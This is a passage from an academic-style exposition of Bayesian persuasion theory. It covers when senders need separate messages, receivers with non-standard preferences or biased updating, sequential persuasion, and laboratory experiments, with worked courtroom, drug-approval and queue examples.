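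## Which messages the sender needs when messages cannot be merged

The delivery customer accepts if the company tells her "morning" and also if it tells her "afternoon". If the company replaced both messages with a single "accept" message, she would learn nothing and would decline.

Merging fails because her acceptance region consists of two separate intervals, and an average of one posterior from each can fall in the gap between them. Because the region is not convex, the recommendation principle no longer holds. Anunrojwong and colleagues note that the sender can still merge messages that lead to the same *posterior*, so he can label each message with the belief it produces and do just as well. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, whereas under the recommendation principle he had only a short list of messages to choose from.

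### Four states and three messages

Anunrojwong and colleagues give an example with four equally likely states, called A, B, C and D here. The receiver can accept or refuse. Refusing scores 0, and accepting scores

max(μ(A), μ(B), μ(C)) − 2/3

so she accepts when one of the first three states has a probability of at least 2/3. The sender always wants her to accept.

| Signal | Probability of acceptance |
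|---|---|
| Silence | 0 |
| Best signal with two messages | 3/8 |
| Full disclosure | 3/4 |
| Noisy signal with three messages | 1 |

With no signal, every state has probability 1/4, so the receiver refuses. Full disclosure makes her accept in A, B and C. No other partitional signal does better, because grouping any of these states with another lowers its probability to one half or less.

With two messages, the threshold of 2/3 limits how often she accepts. Suppose she accepts after a message because A is likely enough. State A and the message occur together with probability at most 1/4, and this joint probability must be at least 2/3 of the message's overall probability, which is therefore at most (1/4) / (2/3) = 3/8. If she accepted after both messages, their probabilities would add up to at most 3/4, but they must add up to 1. So she accepts after only one of them, at most 3/8 of the time.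 The sender reaches this limit by always sending that message in state A and sending it with probability 1/6 in each of the other states.

The optimal signal sends a separate message in each of states A, B and C, and picks one of those three messages at random in state D. Each message then has probability 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and the posterior on its own state is (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4. The receiver accepts after every message. No signal could achieve this with an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse at the prior. If the sender merged the three messages, the receiver would learn nothing and her belief would stay at the prior.

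### A programme that allows for splitting

The sender can still compute his best signal without listing every possible posterior. Let b_a be the probability that the receiver takes action a, and let m_a be the average of the posteriors at which she takes it. This average lies in the *convex hull* of the action region, meaning the smallest convex set that contains the region. Conversely, the sender can split any point in the hull into posteriors that lie in the region itself. He therefore needs to choose only b_a and m_a for each action. Anunrojwong and colleagues multiply the two to get t_a(ω) = b_a m_a(ω), the probability that the state is ω and she takes action a. The problem is then to maximise

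Σ t_a(ω) v(a, ω)

over all actions and states, subject to two conditions:

- in each state, the t_a(ω) add up to the prior μ₀(ω);
- for each action that she sometimes takes, t_a divided by its total lies in the convex hull of the action region.

This is a convex programme because the objective is linear and the feasible set is convex. For an expected-utility maximiser, each region is already convex, so it equals its convex hull and the second condition reduces to the obedience constraints. For other receivers, m_a may be a belief at which the receiver would not take action a. In the four-state example, she always accepts, so her average posterior when she accepts is the prior, but she would refuse if her belief were the prior.

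The convex hull of the acceptance region in that example consists of all posteriors that give D a probability of at most 1/3. The sender can therefore make the receiver always accept if the prior probability of D is at most 1/3, regardless of the probabilities of the other states. If the prior probability of D is 1/2, the receiver can accept in D at most half as often as in A, B and C together, so the highest possible probability of acceptance is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

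The hull can be hard to describe, but Anunrojwong and colleagues find a common case in which it is simple. Suppose there are two actions, the sender always prefers acceptance, and the posteriors at which the receiver strictly refuses form a convex set. The receiver then dislikes uncertainty, in the sense that if she would refuse at two beliefs, she would also refuse at any mixture of them. In this case the convex programme becomes linear. The sender needs only messages that reveal the state and messages that leave the receiver unsure between two states, one she would accept if she knew it and one she would refuse. Each message of the second kind gives the bad state the highest probability at which she still accepts. The same list of messages works for every prior.

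The optimal signal for the queue described earlier has this form. It has four messages that persuade a customer to join:

| Message | People ahead | Average time in system | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join 1 | 0 (76%) or 4 (24%) | 1.97 | 2.21 |
| Join 2 | 0 (59%) or 3 (41%) | 2.24 | 2.10 |
| Join 3 | 1 (64%) or 3 (36%) | 2.72 | 1.91 |
| Join 4 | 2 (93%) or 3 (7%) | 3.07 | 1.77 |

In every row, the average plus 2.5 standard deviations is 7.5, the most that customers will tolerate, so a longer average wait comes with less uncertainty. The operator can announce the average for each message, so he doesn't need four code words.

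If he merged the four messages into "join", the average would be about 2.57 and the standard deviation about 2.02. The total would be about 7.6, and everyone would leave. A single joining message would work if he admitted fewer people when the queue is long. He could admit everyone who finds fewer than four people ahead and about a sixth of those who find four, compared with a quarter under the optimal signal. The share of customers who join would fall only from about 83.0 to 82.7 per cent. So merging messages can make a particular signal fail even when the sender would lose little by redesigning it to use fewer messages.

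### Hidden decisions

The receiver in the four-state example may look irrational, since she accepts when A is likely and when B is likely, but not when it could be either. A racecourse makes her behaviour ordinary. Suppose the states are the four horses that might win a race. For £2, she can buy a ticket that pays £3 if the horse she names wins, but tickets are on sale only for horses A, B and C. A bet on A earns her £1 if A wins and loses £2 otherwise, so at posterior μ it earns

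μ(A) − 2(1 − μ(A)) = 3μ(A) − 2

on average. This is at least zero when μ(A) is at least 2/3. She maximises expected utility, but she makes two choices: whether to buy a ticket, and which horse to name. Someone who observes only the first choice sees the receiver in the example, with her score multiplied by three.

The bookmaker now has four actions to recommend: "don't bet", "bet on A", "bet on B" and "bet on C". The expected payoff from each is linear in the posterior, so the recommendation principle holds again, and under the optimal signal the bookmaker names a horse. Merging the messages would fail because the bettor would no longer know which horse to back. This is consistent with the result about expected-utility maximisers because, although she buys a ticket after every message, her action depends on which horse the message names.

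The same reading works for any score that is the largest of several linear functions,

ρ(μ, a) = max over ℓ of Σ c(a, ℓ, ω) μ(ω)

We can treat each pair (a, ℓ) as an action that pays c(a, ℓ, ω) in state ω. The factory manager was one example, since her score for not buying the report combined two later guesses. Anunrojwong and colleagues describe a more general case in which the receiver chooses an action a, learns more about the state, and then makes a second decision. How much she learns may depend on a. A complete plan consists of a first action and a second decision for each thing she might learn, and its expected payoff is linear in her posterior. Her score for a is the expected payoff from the best plan that begins with a.

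*Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) and *Temporal Risk and the Nature of Induced Preferences* (Machina, 1984) study rankings of this kind, which can violate the independence axiom even though the person maximises expected utility. For example, the racegoer would buy a ticket if she knew that A would win, and also if she knew that B would. If a fair coin decided between A and B, either bet would lose her 50p on average, so she would keep her money.

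Even a dislike of uncertainty can be read as a hidden decision. The standard deviation of a waiting time X equals the smallest value of

E[(X − m)²] / (2s) + s/2

that she can reach by choosing a time m and a positive margin s. For any fixed m and s, this cost is an average over waiting times and so is linear in the posterior. The best m is the average wait and the best s is the standard deviation, which brings the cost down to the standard deviation itself. (If there is no uncertainty, she can bring the cost as close to zero as she likes by shrinking s.) A customer in the queue therefore behaves like an expected-utility maximiser who must plan the rest of her day around a finishing time and a safety margin. Each of the four joining messages calls for a different plan.

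A hidden decision cannot explain a score that is strictly concave in the posterior, because the maximum of linear functions is always convex. A person with a strictly concave score would rather not learn more, but learning more never hurts someone who still has a decision to make.

### Naming the worst cases as well as the action

CVaR is also a maximum of linear functions. With two states and two actions its action regions are intervals, as in the case of the cautious judge, but with more states merging can fail. Suppose a regulator looks at the worst half of outcomes when she decides whether to approve a drug. Approval pays −1 if the drug is harmful, 1 if it is mildly useful and 3 if it is very useful, and rejection pays 0. Of every 16 drugs, 5 are harmful, 6 are mildly useful and 5 are very useful. The company sorts them into two groups:

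| Message | Harmful | Mildly useful | Very useful | Average over the worst half | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 5 | (−3 + 3) / 4 = 0 | approve |
| Y | 2 | 6 | 0 | (−2 + 2) / 4 = 0 | approve |
| X and Y merged | 5 | 6 | 5 | (−5 + 3) / 8 = −0.25 | reject |

In group X, the worst four drugs include one that is very useful, which offsets the three harmful ones. When the groups are merged, mildly useful drugs take its place in the worst half, and that half's average falls below zero. The company's signal is noisy because harmful drugs can receive either message. It wins approval for all 16 drugs, compared with 11 for the best partitional signal. With only one approving message, the company could get at most about 14.7 of the 16 drugs approved.

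Chen repairs the recommendation principle by adding a second label to each message. In the formula for CVaR, each possible value of b gives one linear piece of the score. The piece that attains the maximum is called *active*. The active piece is b = 3 for message X and b = 1 for message Y. Messages that share both an action and an active piece can be merged safely, because the posteriors with that action and piece satisfy linear inequalities and so form a convex set. The company keeps "approve, b = 3" and "approve, b = 1" as separate messages. In the hidden-decision reading, b is the second choice.

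The sender's problem then becomes a linear programme once more. Its variables are q(a, ℓ, ω), the probability that the state is ω and the message names action a and piece ℓ. In each state these probabilities must add up to the prior. For each pair (a, ℓ) and each alternative pair (a′, ℓ′), the obedience constraint is

Σ q(a, ℓ, ω) [c(a, ℓ, ω) − c(a′, ℓ′, ω)] ≥ 0

summed over states. An action has at most one piece per state, so with n actions and m states the programme has at most nm² variables and n²m² obedience constraints. A computer can solve it exactly in a time that grows only polynomially with n and m. The drug company's programme has just 12 variables, since approval has three pieces, rejection has one, and there are three states.

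The method works for any receiver whose linear pieces the sender can list, but the list may be very long. If a receiver will learn one of ten things before choosing among four later decisions, she has 4¹⁰ possible plans, more than a million, and each plan can give a separate piece. Chen proves that when a compact rule describes the pieces without listing them, even deciding whether the sender can reach a given payoff is *NP-hard*. An efficient method for deciding this would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known.

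The proof takes a network of n points and treats each point as an equally likely state. Rejecting always scores 1. Accepting scores the highest total probability of any *clique* of K points, meaning K points that are all linked to one another, or 0 if the network has no such clique. If it has one, the sender can reveal whether the state belongs to it, and the receiver accepts with probability K/n. Otherwise, the receiver never accepts. An efficient method for computing the sender's best payoff could therefore be used to determine whether a network contains a clique of a given size, which is an NP-hard problem.

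This hardness comes mostly from the receiver's objective rather than from persuasion. At the uniform prior, her score for accepting is K/n if a clique exists and 0 otherwise, so working out how she ranks her two actions can be as hard as the sender's problem. Chen also gives an approximate method for cases where the sender cannot list the pieces but can evaluate the receiver's scores and check certain averages that determine them. The method guarantees the sender at least his exact best payoff, but the actions it recommends may be worse for the receiver than her best action by up to a chosen margin.

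### Receivers with feelings about what they know

Information can please or upset someone even if she does nothing with it. In *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) study how an expert should inform such a person when the expert's only goal is to make her as well off as possible. Her payoff u(a, μ) depends on her action a and directly on her belief μ. In the working-paper version, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015) give the example of a job candidate who might learn, five minutes before a talk, that her slides contain embarrassing typos. She would rather not know unless she has her laptop and can fix the slides, in which case the news may be worth the discomfort.

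A receiver is *psychologically information-averse* if she dislikes information whenever her action is held fixed. This holds exactly when u(a, μ) is concave in μ for every action a. She may still want information because she can use it to choose her action. Suppose an assessor's payoff is k times the variance of her belief, p(1 − p), minus the squared error of her report. She still reports p, and her expected squared error is p(1 − p), so her expected payoff is (k − 1)p(1 − p). If k is between 0 and 1, she dislikes information in itself but wants to know everything, because accuracy matters more to her.

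Recommendations can fail with such a receiver. In another of the working paper's examples, action 0 always pays 0 and action 1 pays

p(1 − p) − 1/9

The prior is 0.6, and a signal moves the receiver's belief to 0.1 with probability 3/8 or to 0.9 with probability 5/8. At both posteriors p(1 − p) is 0.09, less than 1/9, so she chooses action 0. If the expert just recommended action 0 each time, her belief would stay at 0.6, where p(1 − p) is 0.24, and she would choose action 1.

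However, an expert who cares about the receiver would never use that signal, because it gives her a payoff of 0, while silence gives her about 0.13. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that some signal made up only of recommendations is optimal for every psychologically information-averse receiver. If each message in an optimal signal is replaced with the action the receiver takes after it, and she follows these recommendations, she takes the same actions as before and knows no more than she did. Her payoff from each action is concave in her belief, so she is at least as well off on average. She has no reason to disobey, because if disobeying made her better off still, the new signal would give her more than the optimal one, which is impossible.

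The last step depends on the expert being benevolent, so that he also gains when the receiver gains by disobeying. A self-interested sender who wanted her to choose action 0 would lose if she disobeyed. He could get her to choose it every time with separate messages that produce posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, but never with a single message that recommends action 0.

The first step, merging messages, depends on concavity. Suppose a receiver has only one action and her payoff is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability she assigns to one of two states, so she prefers to be certain. The only possible recommendation tells her nothing, yet the sender should tell her the truth. She behaves as if she were privately guessing the state and losing the squared error of her guess, and a recommendation that covers only her visible action leaves out that guess.

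If a receiver maximises expected utility, a benevolent expert has no use for noise, because full disclosure is always best for her. A psychological receiver can benefit from noise. Lipnowski and Mathevet describe a saver choosing between an investment and a holiday in Hawaii. If the option she rejects is more tempting than the one she chooses, she loses utility equal to the difference in temptation. The prior probability of perfect weather is 0.6. Suppose that, leaving temptation aside, the investment is worth 0.5 to her and the holiday nothing. If she invests when she believes the probability q of perfect weather is above one half, resisting the holiday lowers her utility by 2q − 1. This loss falls to zero at q = 0.5.

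| What the adviser does | What she does | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Always invests | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Reveals the weather | Invests only if it is bad | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Uses the best noisy signal | Invests 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

Under the noisy signal, the adviser recommends the holiday with probability 1/3 when the weather is perfect, and otherwise recommends the investment. When the receiver invests, the weather is as likely to be bad as good, so she doesn't feel she is missing anything. When she goes on holiday, she knows the weather will be perfect and has nothing to resist.

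Noisy signals are unnecessary when the receiver has certain other feelings about her beliefs. Suppose there are two states and a politician campaigned on a belief equal to the prior. She maximises expected utility minus a reputational loss proportional to how far her announced belief moves from the prior. Her payoff is convex on each side of the prior, with a possible kink at the prior itself. On either side, she gains by spreading posteriors out to the ends, so she needs only the posteriors 0, the prior and 1. A signal with these posteriors is a lottery between full disclosure and no disclosure, so its payoff cannot exceed the better of the two. Lipnowski and Mathevet conclude that she should seek either full information or none, depending on how heavily voters punish a change of mind.

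## Receivers who misread the evidence, in theory and in the laboratory

The judges considered so far all worked out the posterior correctly, even when they scored their verdicts in odd ways. Real people often get it wrong. Many move their beliefs less than Bayes's rule requires, and many give too little weight to how common guilt was before the evidence came in, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. Studies cited in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) found base-rate neglect in actual judges. De Clippel and Zhang assume that the sender makes no such mistakes, since someone who plans his persuasion carefully will probably also take care to get his probabilities right.

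### Mistakes that follow a fixed rule

Suppose that when the correct posterior is μ, the receiver believes D(μ), where the function D may depend on the prior but not on the signal. This receiver is still posterior-sufficient, because a sender who knows the correct posterior can predict her action.

The correct posteriors still average to the prior, so he only has to adjust his value function for her mistake:

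v̌(μ) = the expected value of v(â(D(μ)), ω) when ω has probabilities μ

De Clippel and Zhang prove that the sender's best payoff from a signal is the concave envelope of v̌ at the prior, and that the sender never needs more messages than there are states. Unlike in the Bayesian case, D(μ₀) need not equal μ₀, so an uninformative message may shift the receiver's belief, and sending one is not the same as staying silent.

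A function D exists exactly when the receiver's belief after a message depends only on the ratios between that message's probabilities in the different states. Halving the probability in every state must leave her belief unchanged, and so must any change to the other messages. The most common model of faulty updating, which David Grether proposed in 1980, passes this test:

perceived probability of ω = π(s | ω)^β μ₀(ω)^α / Σ π(s | ω′)^β μ₀(ω′)^α

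When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes's rule. If α is below 1, the receiver neglects the base rate. If β is below 1, she underreacts to the message, and if β is above 1, she overreacts.

Base-rate neglect helps the prosecutor. The courtroom calculations from here on are illustrations, not results from the papers. At a prior of 0.3, a judge with α = 1/2 and β = 1 convicts after the message "guilty" even if 65 per cent of innocent defendants receive it. A Bayesian judge would convict only if that share were at most 3/7, or 43 per cent. The prosecutor therefore gets 76 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60.

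### The conservative judge

Now take a judge who clings to her prior. Her perceived probability of guilt is

k × 0.3 + (1 − k) × posterior

where k measures how conservative she is. She convicts when this reaches one half, which means that the correct posterior must be at least (0.5 − 0.3k)/(1 − k). The prosecutor's best signal produces correct posteriors of 0 and this threshold, so his payoff is

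0.3(1 − k) / (0.5 − 0.3k)

| k | Correct posterior needed | Full disclosure | Best signal | Correct verdicts per 100 under the best signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 0.567 | 0.3 | 0.529 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.429 | 87 |
| 5/7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 |
| above 5/7 | none is enough | 0 | 0 | 70 |

At k = 5/7, conclusive proof raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly one half, so any noise in that evidence would prevent a conviction. A more conservative judge stays below one half even after conclusive proof, so no signal can persuade her to convict.

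Up to k = 5/7, her mistake makes her verdicts more accurate. She demands stronger evidence than she needs, so the prosecutor has to label fewer innocent defendants "guilty". De Clippel and Zhang find the same effect when a firm decides what to tell a shopper about its product. A Bayesian shopper buys too often under the firm's best signal. If the shopper's errors bias her against the product, the firm has to limit its recommendations to cases where the product suits her better. As the error grows, her true average payoff rises until she buys exactly when she should, then falls.

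A sender who cares only about the receiver's action, such as the prosecutor, always prefers a less conservative receiver, but other senders may not. In another of De Clippel and Zhang's examples, a manager can give a new venture to Abe, give it to Bob, or drop it. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe gathers the evidence. He earns 1 from running a good venture, loses 2 from running a bad one, and gets nothing if he isn't chosen. The manager prefers Bob once her belief that the venture is good exceeds 4/5, so Abe has to keep his evidence vague.

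With a Bayesian manager, Abe's best signal produces posteriors of 0 and 4/5, and his expected payoff is 1/4. If the manager puts a weight of 1/10 on her prior, Abe can raise the higher posterior to 5/6 before she turns to Bob. His expected payoff is then 3/10, because he is less likely to end up running a bad venture. De Clippel and Zhang prove more generally that if two different distortion functions are both one-to-one, neither is better for the sender in every problem, even when one of them is Bayes's rule.

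### Overreaction and separate messages

The recommendation principle may fail even when the envelope result still holds. Suppose a drug is equally likely to cure headaches, cure fevers or do harm. A regulator approves it if she thinks the probability of harm is at most 1/4. She overreacts to messages, with α = 1 and β = 2, so she squares each message's probability before applying Bayes's rule.

The company reports "headaches" for every headache cure and "fevers" for every fever cure, and tosses a fair coin to choose between the two reports if the drug is harmful. After either report, the correct probability of harm is 1/3. The regulator squares the probability of the report under each type of drug, comparing 1² with (1/2)², and gets 1/5, so she always approves. If the company replaced both reports with "approve", she would learn nothing, her belief would stay at 1/3, and she would refuse.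 Without randomising its reports, the company could win approval at most two-thirds of the time.

De Clippel and Zhang trace such failures to the shape of D. If D maps straight lines of posteriors to straight lines, then a merged message gives the receiver a mixture of the beliefs she would have held after each separate message, and she still complies. This is the convexity test again, now applied to the correct posteriors. If D bends some line, then recommendations are not enough for some payoffs. The conservative judge's D keeps lines straight, and so does Grether's rule when β is 1, even if the receiver neglects the base rate. With three or more states, any other β bends some lines. With only two states, recommendations are enough as long as D is increasing.

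Overreaction also changes the states in which a sender should make the signal noisy. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) study a receiver who applies a function f to each message probability before using Bayes's rule. The sender has two messages and wants her to take a particular action. If f is strictly concave, his best signal is noisy in at most one state. If f is flat at zero, as the square function is, his best signal is noisy in every state where he cannot always send the favourable message and still persuade her.

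In one of their examples, acting gives the receiver a payoff of 1 in the first state, −1/2 in the second and −1 in the third. The prior probabilities are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. With a Bayesian receiver, the sender sends the favourable message always in the first state, two-thirds of the time in the second and never in the third. If the receiver instead squares the probability of the message in each state, she treats 1/3 as 1/9, so sending the message occasionally in a bad state does less to discourage her from acting. The sender keeps the same probabilities in the first two states and also sends the message a third of the time in the third. The receiver then acts with probability 4/7 instead of 3/7.

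### Same posterior, different beliefs

Squaring preserves the fact that only ratios matter, since halving all of a message's probabilities divides all their squares by four. Most other functions f don't have this property. Take a judge who adds 0.1 to every message probability, perhaps because she can't quite believe that anything is rare. A laboratory reports a match for 70 per cent of guilty defendants and 20 per cent of innocent ones. At a prior of 0.3, the correct posterior after a match is 0.21/0.35 = 0.6. The judge gets

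(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

and convicts.

Now suppose the laboratory has two technicians, assigns each case to one of them by tossing a coin, and prints the technician's name on the report. "Match, signed by Jones" has a probability of 0.35 for guilty defendants and 0.1 for innocent ones. The correct posterior is still 0.6, because the name has nothing to do with guilt. But the judge now gets

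(0.45 × 0.3) / (0.45 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.135 / 0.275 ≈ 0.49

and acquits.

At a posterior of 0.6, the prosecutor's payoff is therefore 1 under one signal and 0 under the other. Because his payoff is not a function of the posterior, there is no envelope to draw. Noise that would be uninformative to a Bayesian now loses the prosecutor convictions. With enough technicians, the judge's belief after a match would fall almost to 0.3, however good the test.

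People can also misread evidence that comes in several parts. De Clippel and Zhang describe a receiver who works out a posterior from each part of a report separately and averages the results. In their example, states A and B are equally likely, and the probability that both parts of the report are positive is γ in each state. The correct posterior after two positives is therefore 1/2. But each part on its own is more likely to be positive in state A, so the receiver's belief in A is (1 + 4γ)/(1 + 8γ), which is 2/3 when γ is 1/4 and 3/5 when γ is 1/2.

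A receiver with *correlation neglect* treats the parts of a signal as independent even when one repeats another. Suppose the prosecutor uses the signal that raises a Bayesian judge's belief in guilt to one half after a "guilty" report, but files the report twice. A judge with correlation neglect counts the evidence twice, so her belief rises to 0.7. The prosecutor can exploit this by making the report less accurate and filing more copies. With two copies he can convict 76 defendants per 100, and with ten copies he can convict 94. De Clippel and Zhang cite a theorem by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a sender with enough messages can get almost any outcome he wants from such a receiver.

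### Evidence in instalments

Even the conservative judge stops being posterior-sufficient if she receives the evidence in stages and updates after each one. Suppose she starts at 1/2 with k = 0.5 and sees the results of two tests, each correct three times out of four. If one result points to guilt and the other to innocence, the correct posterior is 1/2 in either order. But she ends at 0.491 if the result pointing to guilt comes first and at 0.509 if it comes second, so with a threshold of one half, the verdict depends on the order.

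Azrieli and Das (2026) ask in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* whether a sender can gain by sending signals in sequence. He cannot if the receiver is Bayesian, because one signal can always reproduce the effect of a sequence, but he gains in two ways if the receiver is conservative.

The prosecutor can present evidence more than once. At k = 0.8 and a prior of 0.3, conclusive proof of guilt raises the judge's belief only to 0.44, and she acquits. If he presents proof again, her belief rises from 0.44 to 0.552, and she convicts. He can therefore convict every guilty defendant with two signals, although no single signal could convict anyone.

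The prosecutor can also try again after a failure. At k = 0.5, his best single signal convicts 43 defendants per 100. The other 57 are certainly innocent, but the judge's belief that each is guilty is 0.15, not 0. The prosecutor could then order a second test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and 3.1 per cent of innocent ones. After a positive result, a Bayesian who started at 0.15 would move to 0.85, but the judge moves only halfway, to 0.5, and convicts. The second test therefore wins the prosecutor nearly two more convictions per 100 defendants, all of people he knows are innocent.

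Azrieli and Das prove that sequences help in every problem of this type, with two actions and a sender who always wants the same one, if the receiver's updating rule meets three conditions: she never rules out any state, repeated evidence eventually convinces her, and the prior always lies among the beliefs that a signal can give her. In their courtroom example, with a prior of 0.25 and k = 0.5, one signal wins a conviction a third of the time, and no sequence, however long, can win one more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

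Sending a sequence of messages can make noise useful to the sender where it otherwise would not be. The assessor described earlier reports her belief to a sender whose payoff equals her report. If she is Bayesian, or conservative but sees only one message, every signal gives the sender the same payoff. Azrieli and Das take a prior of 1/2 and k = 0.5, which makes that payoff 0.5. If the sender reveals the state, and then keeps repeating the proof when the state is good for him, his payoff approaches 0.625. It rises to about 0.635 if he starts with a noisy message that always appears in the good state and appears 41.5 per cent of the time in the bad one. Azrieli and Das do not know the best possible sequence even in this simple case, because the envelope no longer applies.

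*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the receivers for whom timing never matters are those whose updating is *divisible*, meaning that they reach the same belief whether they process several messages together or one after another. Grether's rule is divisible exactly when α is 1, whatever β is. So overreaction to messages gives the sender no reason to spread them out, but base-rate neglect can. With α = 1/2, the judge's belief drifts towards one half each time she updates, even on a message with no content. If the prosecutor opens with a hearing that presents no evidence, her belief rises from 0.3 to 0.40 and his best payoff from 0.76 to 0.87.

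### Noisy signals in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have tested both sides of the model. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, used nearly the same numbers as the courtroom example. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and the computer drew one at random. The receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender chose among three devices. One always reported the true colour, one reported nothing, and a noisy one reported "red" for every red ball and a fifth of the blue ones. The receiver saw which device the sender had chosen and what it reported. In this part of the experiment, 92 students at the University of Arizona played 30 rounds in fixed roles, with new random partners each round.

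| Device | Share of senders' choices | Red guesses if receivers never err | Red guesses at the observed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 66% | 44% | 39% |
| Accurate | about 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Silent | 9% | 0% | 12% |

The last column combines the devices' accuracy with the rates at which receivers followed each report. Senders mostly chose the noisy device, including in 70 per cent of their choices in the last ten rounds. They gained from it, though by less than the theory predicts. The menu of devices made the task easy, however. When the noisy device reported "red", the ball was red 68 per cent of the time, so receivers had a clear reason to follow the report. The theoretically optimal signal would have left them indifferent between following the report and ignoring it.

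Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, also had senders choose from a short list. As Lu (2017) describes the design in *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion”*, senders put coloured cards into coloured envelopes on a screen. The computer drew one envelope, and the receiver saw its colour and guessed the colour of the card inside. The share of senders who chose the best strategy rose to about 70 per cent after 80 rounds. Receivers guessed optimally more than 90 per cent of the time, but Nguyen's design, unlike Wu and Ye's, gave them help with updating.

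Senders do less well when they have to build the signal themselves. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), senders set the probability of each message with sliders, one for each colour of ball. One ball in three was red, so the best signal reports "red" for every red ball and half the blue ones. The experiment assigned 384 New York University students to six treatments of 25 rounds each. The treatments differed in how likely the sender was to be bound by his original choice, and in whether he could misreport the colour or only withhold it.

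Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information senders gave by computing the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a Bayesian receiver would make. When senders were fully bound, this correlation should have been 0.5, whether they could misreport or only withhold. It averaged 0.34 in the last ten rounds when they could misreport, and 0.77 when they could only withhold.

The figure can be low even when senders reveal a lot of information. Averaged over the red balls, a Bayesian's posterior on red was 0.53, slightly above the predicted 0.50. But if "red" leaves the posterior even slightly below one half, a Bayesian guesses blue every time and the correlation is zero. The prosecutor's first forensic comparison was also informative but left the posterior below the threshold.

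Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 0.34 and 0.77 to *commitment blindness*, meaning that some senders behaved as if they were not committed to their signals, even when they were. Such a sender says "red" every time if he can misreport, which persuades nobody, and discloses every red ball if he can only withhold, which reveals the colour. Most senders did respond to commitment, however. In a treatment where the original signal applied 80 per cent of the time and senders could otherwise change it after seeing the ball, the correlation was 0.43 for their original signals and 0.02 for their revised ones.

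### Thresholds and punishment

In theory, receivers should switch from guessing blue to guessing red at a posterior of one half, but across all receivers the share of red guesses rises gradually with the posterior. Fréchette and colleagues found that most individuals did switch at a threshold, but the threshold varied from person to person. Averaging over these different thresholds produces the gradual rise.

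Someone who guesses red only when the posterior on red is at least 0.7 may be updating conservatively, worrying about the worst cases, or following a rule of thumb, and the threshold alone isn't enough to tell which. To tailor his signal, the prosecutor needs to know the threshold but not its cause.

De Clippel and Zhang show that the sender can then average his value functions over the possible receivers and draw the envelope of the result. Suppose half of all judges convict from a belief of 0.5 and half from 0.7. The prosecutor wins a conviction with probability 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 if he aims for 0.5 and 0.43 if he aims for 0.7, so he does better to satisfy the stricter judges. A sender who knows only that the receiver's belief will be close to the correct one can instead plan for the worst case. If the prosecutor fears that the judge's belief may be 0.05 too low, he aims for 0.55 and secures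 a conviction with probability of about 0.545. Caution makes him reveal more here, but this depends on the payoffs. In Massicot and Langbort's *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2024), a sender with quadratic losses shares less information as the receiver's possible errors grow.

Punishment would be harder for the sender to deal with. Au and Li (2018) combined persuasion with a theory of reciprocity and tested the combined theory in the laboratory. Senders in this experiment chose the posteriors directly, so receivers had no updating to do, as Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) explain in the working-paper version of *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. According to Wu and Ye, the receivers still responded less than the standard theory predicts, and faulty updating cannot be the cause. Au and Li's explanation is that receivers think a sender unkind if he provides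 too little information, and punish him by ignoring his suggestions.

A judge who behaves like this is not posterior-sufficient. Suppose one investigation produces posteriors of 0 and 0.6 with equal probability, and another produces 0.2 three-quarters of the time and 0.6 otherwise. Both average to 0.3, but the first is more informative and would let the judge reach the right verdict 80 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the second. If she resents the less informative investigation, she may convict at a posterior of 0.6 after the first but acquit at the same posterior after the second. The prosecutor would then have to consider the other posteriors his signal could have produced, as well as the one it did produce.

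Wu and Ye's data only weakly support the idea that receivers punish senders for choosing noise. Receivers ignored "red" from the noisy device 14 per cent of the time, which could be punishment. But when the device was silent, they guessed red 12 per cent of the time, even though blue had a probability of 0.7. That mistake can't be punishment, because it rewards the least informative senders. It also lowers the receiver's expected payoff about as much as ignoring the noisy "red" does. Few senders chose the silent device, so the comparison is rough, but ordinary error could account for most of the disobedience.

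## When the choice depends on the rest of the signal or on other people

A judge who resents an uninformative investigation may give different verdicts at the same posterior. A receiver who holds no grudge and makes no mistakes can do this too. To define posterior-sufficiency exactly, write c(π, s) for the action that a receiver takes after message s from signal π, and hold the prior fixed. She is posterior-sufficient if

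c(π, s) = c(π′, s′) whenever s and s′ lead to the same correct posterior

however much the signals π and π′ differ otherwise. The sender needs this condition to draw the envelope.

An expected-utility maximiser meets the condition if her payoff depends only on her action and the state. She may fail it if her payoff also depends on other things the signal affects, such as her later opportunities, the effort of reading the message, or what other people do.

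### A buyer who can keep looking

Mekonnen, Murra-Anton and Pakzad-Hurson (2023), in *Persuaded Search*, study a buyer who inspects one good at a time without being able to see its quality. She either takes the good or gives it up for good and moves on to the next. A payoff one period later is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Suppose every good goes through the same free test, and let m be a good's expected quality after its test. The value of searching, u, then solves

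u = the average of max(m, δu)

Waiting for the next good is worth δu, so she takes the present one if m is at least that much.

In an illustration calculated from this equation, cars are equally likely to be sound (quality 1) or defective (quality 0), and δ is 0.9.

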